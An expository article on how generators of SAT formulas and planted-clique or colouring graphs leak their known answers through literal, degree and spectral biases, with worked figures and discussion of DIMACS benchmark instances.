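# How generated problems with known answers give their answers away

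## What is a known-answer problem, and how can its generator give the answer away?

A known-answer problem is one whose maker knows the correct answer before anyone tries to solve it. Researchers use such problems to train and test solvers, from classical search programs to neural networks. Because they sometimes need millions of problems, they write a program, called a *generator*, that produces problems together with their answers. Each problem, such as a formula or a graph, is an *instance*, and its known yes-or-no or multiple-choice answer is its *label*. Many generators first choose a solution, called the *planted solution*, and then build the instance around it.

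When a generator builds an instance around an answer, it can leave information about the answer that a solver can read off without solving the problem. This information is *leakage*, and a rule that predicts answers from it is a *shortcut*. A shortcut works while instances come from the same generator and fails when the generator changes. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake-news test set, summarizes a similar definition of shortcut learning by Geirhos and colleagues: reliance on rules that succeed on the benchmark and fail once the data shift.

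Researchers accept this risk because they often want problems whose answers nobody can check. Achlioptas, Jia and Moore describe the standard case in *Hiding Satisfying Assignments*. An incomplete solver searches for a solution but cannot prove that there is none, so when it finds nothing, it can be difficult to tell whether the instance has no solution or the solver missed it. Planting a solution removes this doubt, because the maker then knows that one exists, however large the instance is. People who study easy-to-hard generalisation (success on hard problems after training only on easy ones) want the same certainty, because they need hard test problems with answers that no person could have worked out.

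### Two running examples

The first example is Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. A Boolean variable is either true or false. A *literal* is a variable or its negation, a *clause* is a group of literals linked by "or", and a formula is a list of clauses linked by "and". An assignment of truth values satisfies the formula if it makes at least one literal true in every clause. For example, setting x₁ and x₂ to true satisfies the formula (x₁ or not x₂) and (x₂ or x₃), whatever x₃ is. No assignment satisfies the formula (x₁) and (not x₁).

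Most of the formulas below have three literals per clause. Three variables can form eight such clauses, one for each pattern of negations, and any assignment violates exactly one of them. The *clause density* is the number of clauses divided by the number of variables. Random three-literal formulas switch from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable at a density of about 4.27, and exact solvers are especially slow on formulas near that density.

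The second example is a graph with a hidden clique. A graph consists of *vertices* and of *edges* that join pairs of vertices; the *degree* of a vertex is the number of its edges. A *clique* is a set of vertices in which an edge joins every pair. The generator makes a random graph on 1,000 vertices by tossing a fair coin for each of the 499,500 pairs and drawing an edge on heads. It then plants a clique of 20 by picking 20 vertices at random and adding whatever edges are missing among their 190 pairs, about 95 on average. A random graph of this size almost never contains a clique that large by chance (the expected number is below 10⁻¹⁵). Finding the clique takes much more work than checking a proposed one, which takes 190 lookups.

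### Three ways to get a known answer

The most direct way to make a known-answer problem is to draw an instance at random and run an exact solver, one that always ends with a solution or a proof that none exists. The draw doesn't depend on the answer, so the generator doesn't build the answer into the instance. The drawback is that solving can take a long time. In *Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction*, Gal, Ascher and Haber (2026) timed this method with CaDiCaL, a leading SAT solver, and compared it with their own generator, which needs no solver. The times are medians for producing one satisfiable and one unsatisfiable formula near the critical density.

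| Variables | Random formula plus exact solver | Construction without solver |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.26 ms | 1.81 ms |
| 100 | 8.98 ms | 3.64 ms |
| 150 | 66.1 ms | 5.47 ms |
| 200 | 525 ms | 7.42 ms |
| 250 | 4,080 ms | 9.32 ms |

Up to 50 variables, the solver adds almost no time. Its running time grows almost eightfold from 200 to 250 variables. For 1,000 variables, Gal and colleagues extrapolate a solving time of 10¹⁶ milliseconds, or about 300,000 years, compared with a measured 39 milliseconds for construction. That figure is unreliable because it extrapolates to four times the largest measured size, but solving would clearly take much longer than construction.

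The second way is planting. In its simplest form, *naive planting*, the generator picks a truth assignment at random and then draws clauses uniformly from all those that the assignment satisfies. The work grows only in proportion to the length of the formula, but the method changes the instances. Achlioptas and colleagues report that local search, which starts from some assignment and keeps flipping variables, solves naively planted formulas much more easily than satisfiable formulas of comparable size that a solver has selected from random ones. A planted assignment also guarantees only the label "satisfiable"; to guarantee "unsatisfiable", the generator has to build in a contradiction.

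The third way starts from instances that already have labels and rewrites them so that the label survives. Renaming the variables of a formula, for example, cannot change whether it is satisfiable. In *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020) used this method for the database problem of deciding whether one query always returns a subset of what a second query returns. They labelled a small seed set with a theorem prover and then derived 99 further pairs from each seed, applying up to three random label-preserving rewrites at each step. One such rewrite merges two variables of the first query, which can remove results but never add any. The rewriting is fast, and the slow prover runs only on the seeds. The drawback is less variety, since each group of a hundred instances comes from one seed, and the rewrites can introduce regularities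 of their own. A network they trained on such pairs did well on new pairs made in the same way and much worse on pairs from elsewhere. Yehuda and colleagues also prove that, under a common assumption of complexity theory, no fast generator of correctly labelled instances can cover all of a problem as hard as SAT.

### What a generator can reveal

*Solution leakage* helps a solver recover the planted solution itself. If a programmer plants the clique of 20 but forgets to shuffle the vertices, the clique is always on vertices 1 to 20, and a network trained on such graphs can learn to answer "1 to 20" without using any edges. The leak is less obvious in naively planted formulas, where each variable appears more often in the form that agrees with its planted value. Ahmadi, Banihashem and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quiet Planting for k-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry* that a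 majority vote over these appearances solves the formulas in linear time.

*Label leakage* helps a solver to guess the label without finding a solution or a proof. For example, to make an unsatisfiable three-literal formula, the solver-free generator of Gal and colleagues picks three variables, includes all eight possible clauses on them, and adds other clauses as filler. Every assignment violates one of the eight, so the formula is certain to be unsatisfiable. Every unsatisfiable formula from this generator therefore contains such a block, which no satisfiable formula can contain, so a few lines of code that look for the block will label every instance correctly. The same code would mislabel nearly every random unsatisfiable formula as satisfiable, because random formulas rarely contain the block. Gal and colleagues warn in general terms that models may overfit to artifacts of a generation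 algorithm. This shortcut cannot have inflated their test scores, since they measured those on a separate benchmark with labels from an exact solver.

An instance can also show that a solution was planted without showing what the solution is. To detect this, one compares the instance with the *reference distribution*, the distribution of instances without a planted solution. In the clique example, these are plain coin-toss graphs. The comparison uses the standard deviation, which measures how widely a quantity's values typically spread around their average and is the square root of the average squared distance from that average. A z-score is a value's distance from the average divided by the standard deviation. A z-score of 0.3 is unremarkable, while one of 5 almost never happens by chance.

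A coin-toss graph on 1,000 vertices has 249,750 edges on average, with a standard deviation of about 353. Planting a clique of 20 vertices adds about 95 edges, which raises the z-score of the edge count by only 0.27. If half the graphs contain a planted clique, guessing "planted" whenever the count is above 249,750 is right about 55% of the time. There may be no efficient test that does much better. *On optimal distinguishers for Planted Clique* (Nagda and Raghavendra, 2025) proves that edge counting is essentially the best any efficient algorithm can do in large graphs, if the clique size is well below the square root of the number of vertices and the widely believed planted clique hypothesis holds.

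Whether this trace matters depends on the task. If the task is to say whether a graph contains a clique of 20, and every "yes" graph has a planted clique, then a solver can get the label by detecting the planting, and the surplus of edges is label leakage. If every graph in the test contains a clique and the task is to find it, knowing that one exists gives no advantage.

Detecting a planted structure also may not help anyone locate it. The edge count is one number for the whole graph, so it doesn't show which vertices belong to a planted clique. Researchers believe that reliable detection and recovery become feasible at the same clique sizes, but in other problems detection can be easier than recovery. Schramm and Wein (2020), in *Computational Barriers to Estimation from Low-Degree Polynomials*, study a block of slightly raised numbers hidden in a large symmetric table of noise. For example,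 the table might have a million rows and a million columns, with noise of standard deviation 1. The generator picks about 31,600 of the indices at random and adds 0.008 to every entry where a picked row crosses a picked column. The sum of the whole table then has a z-score of about 5.6, which is near-conclusive evidence that something is there. The sum of a single picked row has a z-score of about 0.25, which is too small to make it stand out among a million other rows.

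Cleverer methods than adding up rows exist, but nobody knows an efficient one that finds the block in this range. Schramm and Wein prove that algorithms that amount to low-degree polynomials in the entries fail there. This large class includes many of the best known methods for such problems. Li (2026), in *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II*, argues that even roughly recovering the block takes time exponential in a power of the table's size. Li's result is conditional on a conjecture about low-degree polynomials, and others have since found counterexamples to the conjecture's general form. So there is good evidence for the gap between detecting and locating, but no unconditional proof. The gap also depends partly on the choice of reference distribution. When Schramm and Wein compared the planted table with noise that had the same averages and correlations, the gap shrank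 but did not close.

### What does not count as leakage

Some writers use "leakage" for anything in an evaluation that lets a model use information it should not have. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) uses the term this way and counts *contamination*, the presence of test items in the training data, as one form of it. In the paper's example, from a set of school mathematics problems, a language model that continues "Jerica is" with exactly "twice Louis' age" has very likely seen the question before. Fresh instances remove contamination because it concerns particular items. Leakage in the narrower sense used here remains, because a generator leaves the same regularities in every batch.

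Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, show this with CLadder, a popular generator of yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. They generated 9,866 new questions. Many of those about the average effect of a treatment can be answered without using the causal graph the question describes, by comparing the first two probabilities in the text and checking whether the question asks about an "increase" or a "decrease". A random forest, a simple classifier built from many decision trees, averaged 87% across all question types after training on superficial features of the text. A language model trained on old CLadder questions could also use the patterns they share with new ones, even if it remembers none of the old questions.

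Exploiting a flaw in the program that checks the answers is a different problem. Suppose a checker tests whether an edge joins every pair of vertices in a submitted list but does not count the vertices. It will accept an empty list as a clique of 20. Removing every clue from the graphs would not fix this, because the flaw is in the checker.

Finally, a solver may use any structure that belongs to the problem itself. If a clause consists of a single literal, that literal must be true in every satisfying assignment, however the formula was generated. Parity equations, which fix whether the number of true variables in a group is odd or even, are a larger example. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for linear equations, solves any system of them, planted or not, so using it is legitimate.

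Gaussian elimination can also be a shortcut, however. Ahmadi and colleagues note that techniques based on it solve the SAT formulas that their own generator plants, although elimination is not a general method for SAT. It works on these formulas because the generator picks clauses by a rule similar to parity, and it would fail on ordinary random clauses. They suggest adding a small amount of noise to make the shortcut less effective.

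## How do clause patterns reveal a planted truth assignment?

Naive planting biases the signs of the literals, that is, whether each variable appears plain or negated. A clause on three given variables can have eight sign patterns. The generator never uses the one that the planted assignment violates, and it draws the other seven equally often. A literal *agrees* with the planted assignment if the assignment makes it true. The patterns divide by number of agreeing literals as follows:

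| Agreeing literals in the clause | Number of patterns | Agreeing literals in total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0 | 1, never used | none |

The seven patterns in use contain 21 literals, of which 12 agree with the planted assignment, so each literal agrees 4/7 of the time, or about 57%. In a random formula without a planted solution, a literal agrees with any assignment picked in advance half the time. In *Generating Hard Satisfiable Formulas by Hiding Solutions Deceptively*, Jia, Moore and Strain give this imbalance as the reason naive planting tends to produce easy formulas.

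### How much a majority vote recovers

The simplest way to use the bias is a majority vote, which counts each variable's plain and negated appearances and chooses the value that makes more of them true. If a variable appears d times, the appearances that agree with its planted value outnumber the others by d/7 on average, with a standard deviation of just under √d. This lead has a z-score of √(d/48), from which the normal approximation gives the probability that the vote is right.

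At the critical density of 4.27 clauses per variable, a variable appears about 12.8 times on average, because each clause has three literals. About 7.3 of these appearances agree with the planted value and 5.5 don't. The z-score is 0.52, so a majority vote over a variable's appearances gives the planted value for roughly 70% of the variables. With 100 appearances per variable, which requires a density of 33, the z-score is 1.44 and the vote is right for about 93%.

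In a formula with 1,000 variables at the critical density, the majority vote gets about 700 values right, compared with 500 for coin tosses. This is a good start for a search but not a solution. The claim by Ahmadi and colleagues that a majority vote solves naively planted formulas therefore holds only if the density is high enough. *Planted Random 3SAT with a Small Fraction of 1-Clauses* (Arbitman, 2012) states that the number of clauses per variable must be at least of order log n, where n is the number of variables.

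The logarithm arises because the votes must be right for every variable at once. If each of n variables appears d times, the chance of a wrong vote shrinks roughly like e^(−d/96), and the expected number of wrong votes is about n times that. Keeping that number below one requires d to grow in proportion to log n, and the total number of clauses in proportion to n log n. By the normal approximation, the expected number of wrong votes falls to one at about 460 appearances per variable, or 153,000 clauses, for a formula with 1,000 variables, and at about 1,080 appearances per variable for a formula with a million variables.

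A cleverer method could work with fewer clauses, but not with fewer than order n log n. A clause is *critical* for a variable if that variable's literal is the only true one in it (Vyas, 2018, *Super Strong ETH is False for Random k-SAT*). If a variable has no critical clause, flipping it gives another solution, and nothing in the formula shows which of the two the generator planted. On average, one in seven of a variable's appearances is in a critical clause. At density 4.27, variables therefore have an average of 1.8 critical clauses each, and about 16% have none. The expected number of variables with none falls to one at a density of about 16 for 1,000 variables and 32 for a million.

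Getting a partial hint about the planted assignment takes far fewer clauses. *On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions* (2013) proves that when single literals are biased, on the order of √n log n clauses are enough to find an assignment that agrees with the planted one noticeably more often than chance. For example, 14,000 clauses on a million variables mention only about 42,000 of them, mostly once each. Voting on those variables gets about 24,000 right, compared with 21,000 by guessing. The extra 3,000 is six times the standard deviation of the number correct when all million variables are guessed at random.

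Longer clauses weaken the bias because the generator excludes only one sign pattern per clause, and longer clauses have more possible patterns. With five literals per clause, a literal agrees with the planted assignment 16/31 of the time, or 51.6%. Near the critical density for such formulas, about 21 clauses per variable, a variable appears about 105 times on average, yet the vote is right for only about 63% of variables.

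### Why solutions lie near the planted one

A solver usually doesn't need the planted assignment, since any solution will do. Naive planting also helps the solver find one, because it produces formulas with many solutions that resemble the planted one. To see this, consider a random clause of the formula and another assignment that agrees with the planted one on a share α of the variables.

On the clause's three variables, this other assignment violates exactly one sign pattern. If it agrees with the planted assignment on all three, which has probability α³ in a large formula, the pattern is the one that the generator never uses. Otherwise the pattern is one of the seven in use, and the clause has it with probability 1/7. The other assignment therefore violates the clause with probability (1 − α³)/7 and satisfies it with probability (6 + α³)/7. If the density is r, the formula has rn clauses,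 and the expected number of solutions with agreement α is

C(n, αn) × ((6 + α³)/7)^(rn),

where C(n, αn) is the number of assignments with that agreement. Achlioptas and colleagues derive the formula for clauses of any length k, with (1 − α^k)/(2^k − 1) as the probability of a violation.

The number of assignments that agree with the planted one on a fraction α of the variables is largest at α = 1/2 and falls off equally on both sides. The probability that an assignment is a solution rises steadily with α, so the product of the two, the expected number of solutions, always peaks above α = 1/2. At α = 1/2 the number of assignments is flat, so the slope comes entirely from the probability. Each additional agreeing variable there multiplies the expected number of solutions by e^(6r/49), which is about 1.7 at density r = 4.27. At that density, the expected number peaks at an agreement of about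 76%.

These expected numbers are averages over formulas, so a few formulas with very many solutions can make them large even when a typical formula has no solutions at that level of agreement. But if the expected number is close to zero, almost no formula has any.

Local search counts violated clauses rather than solutions, but the number of violated clauses has the same slope. A random starting assignment agrees with the planted one on about half the variables. From there, at density 4.27, flipping a variable with the wrong value repairs 1.83 clauses on average and breaks 1.37. For a variable with the right value, these averages are reversed. The difference of 0.46 is small compared with the standard deviation of about 1.8 for a single flip, but a search that makes thousands of flips and favours those that reduce violations will tend to drift towards the planted assignment. Jia and colleagues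 describe the slope as a "push" towards it, and their experiments with WalkSAT, a standard local search program, fit this account.

### Why planted formulas have many solutions

Planting also makes formulas with more solutions more likely to appear. Once the generator has picked an assignment, every formula of the chosen length that the assignment satisfies is equally likely. A formula with 1,000 solutions can arise from 1,000 different assignments, while a formula with a single solution can arise from only one, so the generator produces the first 1,000 times as often. Vyas states a lemma, taken from an unpublished manuscript by Ben-Sasson, Bilu and Gutfreund, that the probability of a formula is proportional to its number of solutions. Drawing random formulas and keeping the satisfiable ones would instead make both formulas equally likely.

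This tilt matters when researchers use planted formulas to predict how a solver will do on ordinary satisfiable ones. A solver that does well only on formulas with many solutions will look better on the planted set. But no satisfiable formula is under-represented by more than a factor equal to the average number of solutions of a satisfiable random formula. So if a solver's failure rate on planted formulas is tiny even when multiplied by this factor, the solver must also succeed on most satisfiable random formulas.

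Vyas uses this argument to carry over an algorithm that is faster than exhaustive search but still takes exponential time. The argument is applied to formulas with long clauses near the critical density, where the average number of solutions is small enough for it to work. It gives no guarantee for a solver that fails on 1% of planted formulas, because the factor can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

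### Why more clauses strengthen the signal

Adding clauses makes a random formula harder to satisfy, but in a planted formula, each new clause rules out other assignments and never the planted one. Each clause also adds three literals, each of which agrees with the planted assignment 4/7 of the time. In a majority vote among a variable's literals, the planted value's average lead grows in proportion to the density (the number of clauses per variable), while the lead's standard deviation grows only with the square root of the density.

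| Clause density | Variables the vote gets right | Growth in expected solutions per additional agreeing variable, at α = 1/2 | Agreement at which expected solutions peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | × 1.4 | 64.5% |
| 4.27 | 70% | × 1.7 | 75.9% |
| 6 | 73% | × 2.1 | 89.6% |
| 10 | 79% | × 3.4 | 98.5% |

Above a density of about 5.2, the expected number of solutions that agree with the planted assignment on half the variables is below one and shrinks exponentially as n grows. The remaining solutions are closer to the planted assignment, and both the vote and the slope lead towards them. A benchmark designer who adds clauses to make naively planted formulas harder may therefore make them easier.

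Cook and Mitchell (1997), in *Finding Hard Instances of the Satisfiability Problem*, report a proof by Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou that any local search almost always solves satisfiable random three-literal formulas with at least order n² clauses, where n is the number of variables. For 1,000 variables, that is on the order of a million clauses. The majority vote needs only order n log n clauses.

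At such densities, however, the bias is not specific to planted formulas. *On the random satisfiable process* (2008) notes that once the number of clauses per variable reaches order log n, planted formulas and uniformly chosen satisfiable formulas have essentially the same distribution, because there is typically only one solution. A majority vote is therefore not a shortcut there, since it would work equally well on satisfiable formulas selected from random ones, although these would be hard to find because random formulas this dense are almost never satisfiable. Near the critical density the two distributions differ, so good performance on one is weaker evidence of good performance on the other.

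### Early attempts to remove the bias

Miyano and Iwama saw the problem early. In *指定された分布パラメータを満足する SAT の例題生成について* (1993), a Japanese paper on generating SAT formulas with prescribed literal counts, they ask for what they call statistical safety. If a generator's satisfiable formulas nearly always had more literals per clause than its unsatisfiable ones, for example, a simple calculation would usually give the right label. They settle for making the two kinds of formula similar in the number of literals per clause and the number of times each literal appears.

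One generator for satisfiable formulas lets the user set how many times each literal appears. It picks an assignment, puts one literal that the assignment makes true into each clause, and fills the other two places at random with literals that haven't yet reached their required number. If the user makes every variable appear equally often in plain and negated form, a majority vote on any variable always ends in a tie.

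Balancing the counts removes the bias of single literals but makes the bias of pairs larger than under naive planting. Half of all literals must agree with the planted assignment, and the one literal guaranteed to agree in each clause already accounts for two thirds of these, so only about a quarter of the remaining literals can agree. If two literals are picked from the same clause, exactly one of them agrees with the planted assignment in about 5/8 of cases, compared with 1/2 in a random formula and 4/7 in a naively planted one.

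Asahiro, Iwama and Miyano contributed formulas from this line of work to DIMACS, a widely used set of test problems, where the formulas became known as the AIM instances. They explain in the accompanying note that each satisfiable formula has exactly one solution and comes from a newer generator. It is based on the same idea as their generator for unsatisfiable formulas, which starts from a contradiction and expands it step by step. The satisfiable formulas have 50 to 200 variables and densities from 1.6 to 6.

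A formula with a single solution at such a low density must have an unusual structure. Every variable needs a critical clause, one in which it supplies the only true literal, because otherwise flipping the variable would give a second solution. No clause can be critical for two variables, so at 1.6 clauses per variable, at least 62.5% of the clauses must contain exactly one true literal, compared with about 43% (3/7) in a naively planted formula.

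According to SATLIB's *AIM Instances*, a page in an online library of SAT problems, a fast preprocessing step solves all of these formulas. The step tries out values and rejects those that lead to a contradiction. The exact solver SATZ needed at most two backtracks on any of them, but WalkSAT and similar local search programs did very badly at densities 1.6 and 2.0. A designer who tested the formulas only with local search might have concluded that they were hard.

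Van Gelder (1993) contributed another formula generator to the DIMACS collection. Achlioptas and colleagues group his work with that of Asahiro, Iwama and Miyano, and judge that these more sophisticated schemes were somewhat better but still produced formulas that were easy to solve.

### From counting literals to comparing pairs

A solver can exploit bias in pairs of literals even when single literals show none. Flaxman's 2003 algorithm does this with a spectral method, using the eigenvectors of a table built from the formula. In a simple version, the table has one row and one column for each variable. Each clause adds 1 to the entry for every pair of its variables that are both plain or both negated, and subtracts 1 from the entry for every pair whose signs differ.

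In a naively planted formula, each clause that two variables share adds −1/7 on average to their table entry if their planted values are equal, and +1/7 if they differ. A single entry is almost useless, because in a formula with 1,000 variables at density 4.27, a given pair shares only 0.026 clauses on average. But the whole table is a noisy version of a pattern that depends only on which variables have equal planted values.

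An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per variable, that multiplication by the table only rescales. Without noise, the eigenvector with the most negative scaling factor would have one sign for all variables planted as true and the other sign for all those planted as false. Noise can make some signs wrong, but it grows more slowly than the pattern, which grows in proportion to the density. Above some constant density, the signs are right for most variables. Pairs don't determine which group is true, so the solver tries both.

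The result is a first guess, like the one from a majority vote, and the algorithm still has to correct the remaining errors. *On the random satisfiable process* reports that Flaxman's algorithm, which draws on Alon and Kahale's method for colouring graphs, solves planted three-literal formulas with high probability once the density exceeds some constant. The algorithm also handles generators that use the seven allowed patterns with unequal frequencies, including some for which a majority vote gives no information.

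How much a designer gains by removing a bias depends on which biases remain. A generator's *distribution complexity* is the smallest number of literals in a clause whose signs, taken together, show a bias. It is 1 for naive planting and 2 if single literals are balanced but pairs are not. *Subsampled Power Iteration* (2014) proves that at complexity 2, order n log n clauses are enough to recover the whole planted assignment, in time of the same order. A majority vote needs the same order of clauses on naively planted formulas, so balancing only single literals raises the number of clauses needed by at most a constant factor. At complexity 3, the paper's method needs order n^1.5 log n clauses.

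## How do vertex degrees reveal a planted clique or colouring?

Planting a solution in a graph usually changes how many edges some vertices have. A solver can count a vertex's edges as easily as it can count a variable's plain and negated appearances in a formula. As with formulas, what the solver learns from the count depends on how large the change is compared with chance variation.

### How much a clique raises degrees

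In a coin-toss graph on n vertices, each vertex has n − 1 possible edges, so its expected degree is (n − 1)/2. Each toss has a variance of 1/4, so the degree has a standard deviation of √(n − 1)/2, or about √n/2. Planting a clique of k vertices connects each member to all k − 1 other members, instead of to half of them on average. This raises each member's expected degree by (k − 1)/2 and leaves the degrees of vertices outside the clique unchanged.

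With 1,000 vertices, the standard deviation of a vertex's degree is 15.8. For several clique sizes k, the table shows the rise in a clique member's degree and how many members a solver finds by taking the k vertices with the highest degrees. The member counts use the normal approximation.

| Clique size k | Rise in degree | Rise in standard deviations | Members among the top k | Members among k random vertices |
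|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.5 | 0.6 | 1 or 2 | 0.4 |
| 30 | 14.5 | 0.9 | 4 or 5 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 24.5 | 1.6 | 19 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 49.5 | 3.1 | 85 | 10 |
| 180 | 89.5 | 5.7 | 179 or 180 | 32 |

At k = 100, a typical clique member has about as many edges as the best-connected of the 900 outsiders, so the two groups overlap. But a solver can correct the 15 or so mistakes in its first guess by keeping every vertex that has edges to at least three quarters of the guessed vertices. This works because a member has edges to about 92 of the 100 guessed vertices, while an outsider has edges to about 50, with a standard deviation of 5. At k = 30, the first guess is too poor for this correction to work.

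Sorting vertices by degree finds the whole clique only if every member has more edges than every vertex outside it. The largest chance deviation in degree among n vertices grows like √(n log n), so the clique must be at least that large, up to a constant factor. Kucera (1993; journal version 1995) makes this observation in *Expected complexity of graph partitioning problems* for a planted *independent set*, a set of vertices with no edges among them. Swapping edges and non-edges turns one problem into the other, so the vertices of a planted independent set have unusually low degrees.

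### What eigenvectors add

Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov removed the logarithm with a spectral method in *Finding a large hidden clique in a random graph* (1998). They write the graph as a table with a row and a column for each vertex, with a 1 where an edge joins the two vertices and a 0 elsewhere. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, or scaling factor, mostly reflects the overall density of edges. The eigenvector with the second-largest eigenvalue has most of its weight on the clique if the clique is large enough. The algorithm takes the k vertices with the largest entries in this second eigenvector, ignoring signs, and applies the three-quarters rule described above.

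The method works because a clique of k vertices produces an eigenvalue of about k/2, while the random edges in a graph of n vertices produce eigenvalues only up to about √n. With 1,000 vertices, that limit is about 32. A clique of 100 vertices stands out because its eigenvalue is about 44 (k/2 is slightly too high for a graph this small), but a clique of 30 produces an eigenvalue of only about 15, which is within the range of the random edges.

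The proof covers cliques of at least 10√n vertices, which is 316 in a graph with 1,000 vertices. Sorting by degree is typically enough at about 180. By the normal approximation, the proof covers smaller cliques than sorting typically finds only in graphs with more than very roughly 100 million vertices, although the method itself works on smaller cliques than the proof requires.

Alon and colleagues then reduce the constant 10 to any fixed positive number. They try every set of s vertices and, for each set, run the algorithm on the vertices that have edges to all s of them. If the s vertices belong to the clique, this selection keeps all the other clique members, while each of the s vertices eliminates about half of the remaining vertices outside the clique.

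The same effect strengthens the degree signal. In a graph with 1,000 vertices and a clique of 30, the degrees of clique members stand out by 0.9 standard deviations in the whole graph, by 1.2 among the neighbours of one member, and by 1.6 among the common neighbours of two. But for a clique of √n vertices, the algorithm tries sets of eight, and 1,000 vertices have about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ of those, so the search is impractical even though its running time is polynomial.

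The algorithm in *Finding hidden cliques in linear time* (Feige and Ron, 2010) also finds cliques whose size is a large enough constant times √n. It takes on the order of n² steps, about as long as reading the graph, although Peres (2010) notes that their analysis guarantees success only with probability 2/3. No efficient method is known for cliques much smaller than √n, and none exists if the planted clique hypothesis is true.

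### Colour classes of different sizes

A colouring gives each vertex a colour so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. To plant one, a generator divides the vertices into colour classes and draws edges only between different classes. Members of a small class then have more possible neighbours than members of a large one. Suppose 900 vertices form classes of 200, 300 and 400, and two vertices of different classes share an edge with probability 0.1.

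| Class size | Possible neighbours | Expected degree | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 700 | 70 | 7.9 |
| 300 | 600 | 60 | 7.3 |
| 400 | 500 | 50 | 6.7 |

A solver can assign vertices with more than 65 edges to the smallest class, those with fewer than 55 to the largest, and the rest to the middle one. This puts about 67% of the vertices in the right class, compared with 44% for always guessing the largest class. The result is a good starting point for a search, though it is not yet a valid colouring.

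Three classes of 300 remove this signal, because every vertex then has an expected degree of 60. The sizes need not be exactly equal. If the generator picks each vertex's colour at random, as Kucera's does, a class typically differs from 300 by about 14 vertices, which changes its members' expected degree by only 1.4.

The number of neighbours two vertices share still gives information about their classes. Two vertices of the same class can both have edges to any of the 600 vertices outside it, so they share 600 × 0.1², or 6, neighbours on average. Two vertices of different classes can share neighbours only in the third class, so they share 3 on average. The standard deviations are about 2.4 and 1.7, so one pair is weak evidence, but each vertex belongs to 899 pairs, and their evidence can be combined. In much sparser graphs, where most pairs share no neighbours, equal classes can hide a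 colouring far better.

Kucera bases an algorithm on this difference. It takes a sample of vertices, estimates how many neighbours each pair in the sample shares, and groups the pairs that share many. It then puts every other vertex into the class where it has no sampled neighbours. Kucera proves that, for a fixed edge probability, the algorithm recovers the planted colouring of almost all graphs if the number of colours is at most a small constant times √(n/log n). With few colours, the algorithm needs only a small part of the graph, so finding the colouring takes less time than checking it.

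### Evening out the degrees

A designer can try a similar repair for cliques by removing some edges between members and outsiders. With n = 1,000 and k = 100, a member has 99 edges inside the clique and an average of 900q outside it, where q is the probability of an edge to an outsider. The total equals the ordinary average of 499.5 if q is 0.445.

This repair also removes an average of 100 × 0.055, or 5.5, edges from each outsider, so members still have slightly more edges than outsiders. The gap is only about a third of a standard deviation, too small to identify members. But naive planting put the total number of edges 2,475 above that of a coin-toss graph, and the repair puts it 2,475 below, so the planting is just as easy to detect from the total as before.

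Kucera closes the gap between members and outsiders by lowering q further, to 0.438 in this example, which slightly worsens the shortage of edges. A generator by Brockington and Culberson avoids the shortage by keeping q at 0.445 and raising the edge probability among outsiders to 0.506.

*Hard Optimization Problems have Soft Edges* (2022) uses a construction that preserves each vertex's degree exactly. Before adding an edge between two clique members, the generator picks two vertices outside the clique at random and moves edges among the four. For example, it can remove an edge between each member and a different outsider, then join the two members to each other and the two outsiders to each other, which leaves all four degrees unchanged. Planting the clique takes about 2,475 of these exchanges and gives the same average frequencies as Brockington and Culberson's setting, 0.445 and 0.506.

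None of these repairs removes the signal in shared neighbours:

| Generator | Expected degree: member / outsider | Neighbours shared by two members | Neighbours shared by two outsiders | Edges compared with a coin-toss graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain planting | 549 / 499.5 | 323 | 250 | +2,475 |
| q = 0.445 | 499.5 / 494 | 276 | 244 | −2,475 |
| q = 0.438 (Kucera) | 493.3 / 493.3 | 271 | 244 | −3,094 |
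| q = 0.445, outsiders at 0.506 | 499.5 / 499.5 | 276 | 250 | 0 |

Two members share the other 98 members as neighbours, and thinning their edges to non-members offsets only part of this. The difference of 26 in the last row is about two standard deviations for a single pair. Kucera shows that counting shared neighbours recovers the planted set, with or without equal degrees, once its size is at least a constant times √(n log n). Sorting by degree, the simplest method, requires the same order of size. Evening out the degrees therefore defeats sorting, but counting shared neighbours still recovers planted sets of that order.

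The repair even makes the spectral signal somewhat stronger. The clique's eigenvalue, calculated from the average edge frequencies, rises from about 44 under plain planting to about 55 in the last two rows of the table, compared with about 32 for the noise. This is partly because members now have fewer edges to outsiders than chance would give them, which increases the contrast between the two groups. Balancing the literals in a planted formula similarly strengthens the bias in pairs.

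A designer could also leave the edge probabilities alone and choose which vertices form the clique. Suppose coin tosses decide the edges of a 1,000-vertex graph, and the designer plants a clique on the 30 vertices with the lowest degrees. Those vertices still have about 20 fewer edges than average afterwards. In *How to Hide a Clique?*, Feige and Grinberg study an adversary who may place the clique wherever it is hardest to find. They show that the known efficient algorithms can be extended to this case for a clique of about √n vertices in an n-vertex graph.

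### The camouflaged DIMACS graphs

Brockington and Culberson wrote their generator for the DIMACS solver challenge of 1992–1993 and described the approach in *Camouflaging independent sets in quasi-random graphs* (1996). DIMACS lists twelve of their graphs, known as the brock graphs, with 200, 400 or 800 vertices and hidden cliques of 12 to 33 vertices. Each hidden clique is larger than the cliques that normally arise by chance. In brock800_1, for instance, the hidden clique has 23 vertices. A random graph with as many vertices and edges would contain dozens of cliques of 21 vertices but almost never one of 23.

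The program plants an independent set, adjusts the edge probabilities, and then swaps edges and non-edges, turning the set into a clique. The user chooses a hiding depth from 0 to 4. Depth 0 is plain planting, and depth 1 gives all vertices the same expected degree. The deeper settings target greedy search, which picks a well-connected vertex, keeps only its neighbours, and repeats. Each correct pick strengthens the degree signal among the remaining vertices. Depth 2 therefore balances the degrees after one correct pick. This requires removing more of the edges between clique members and other vertices, so members have fewer edges than average in the full graph.

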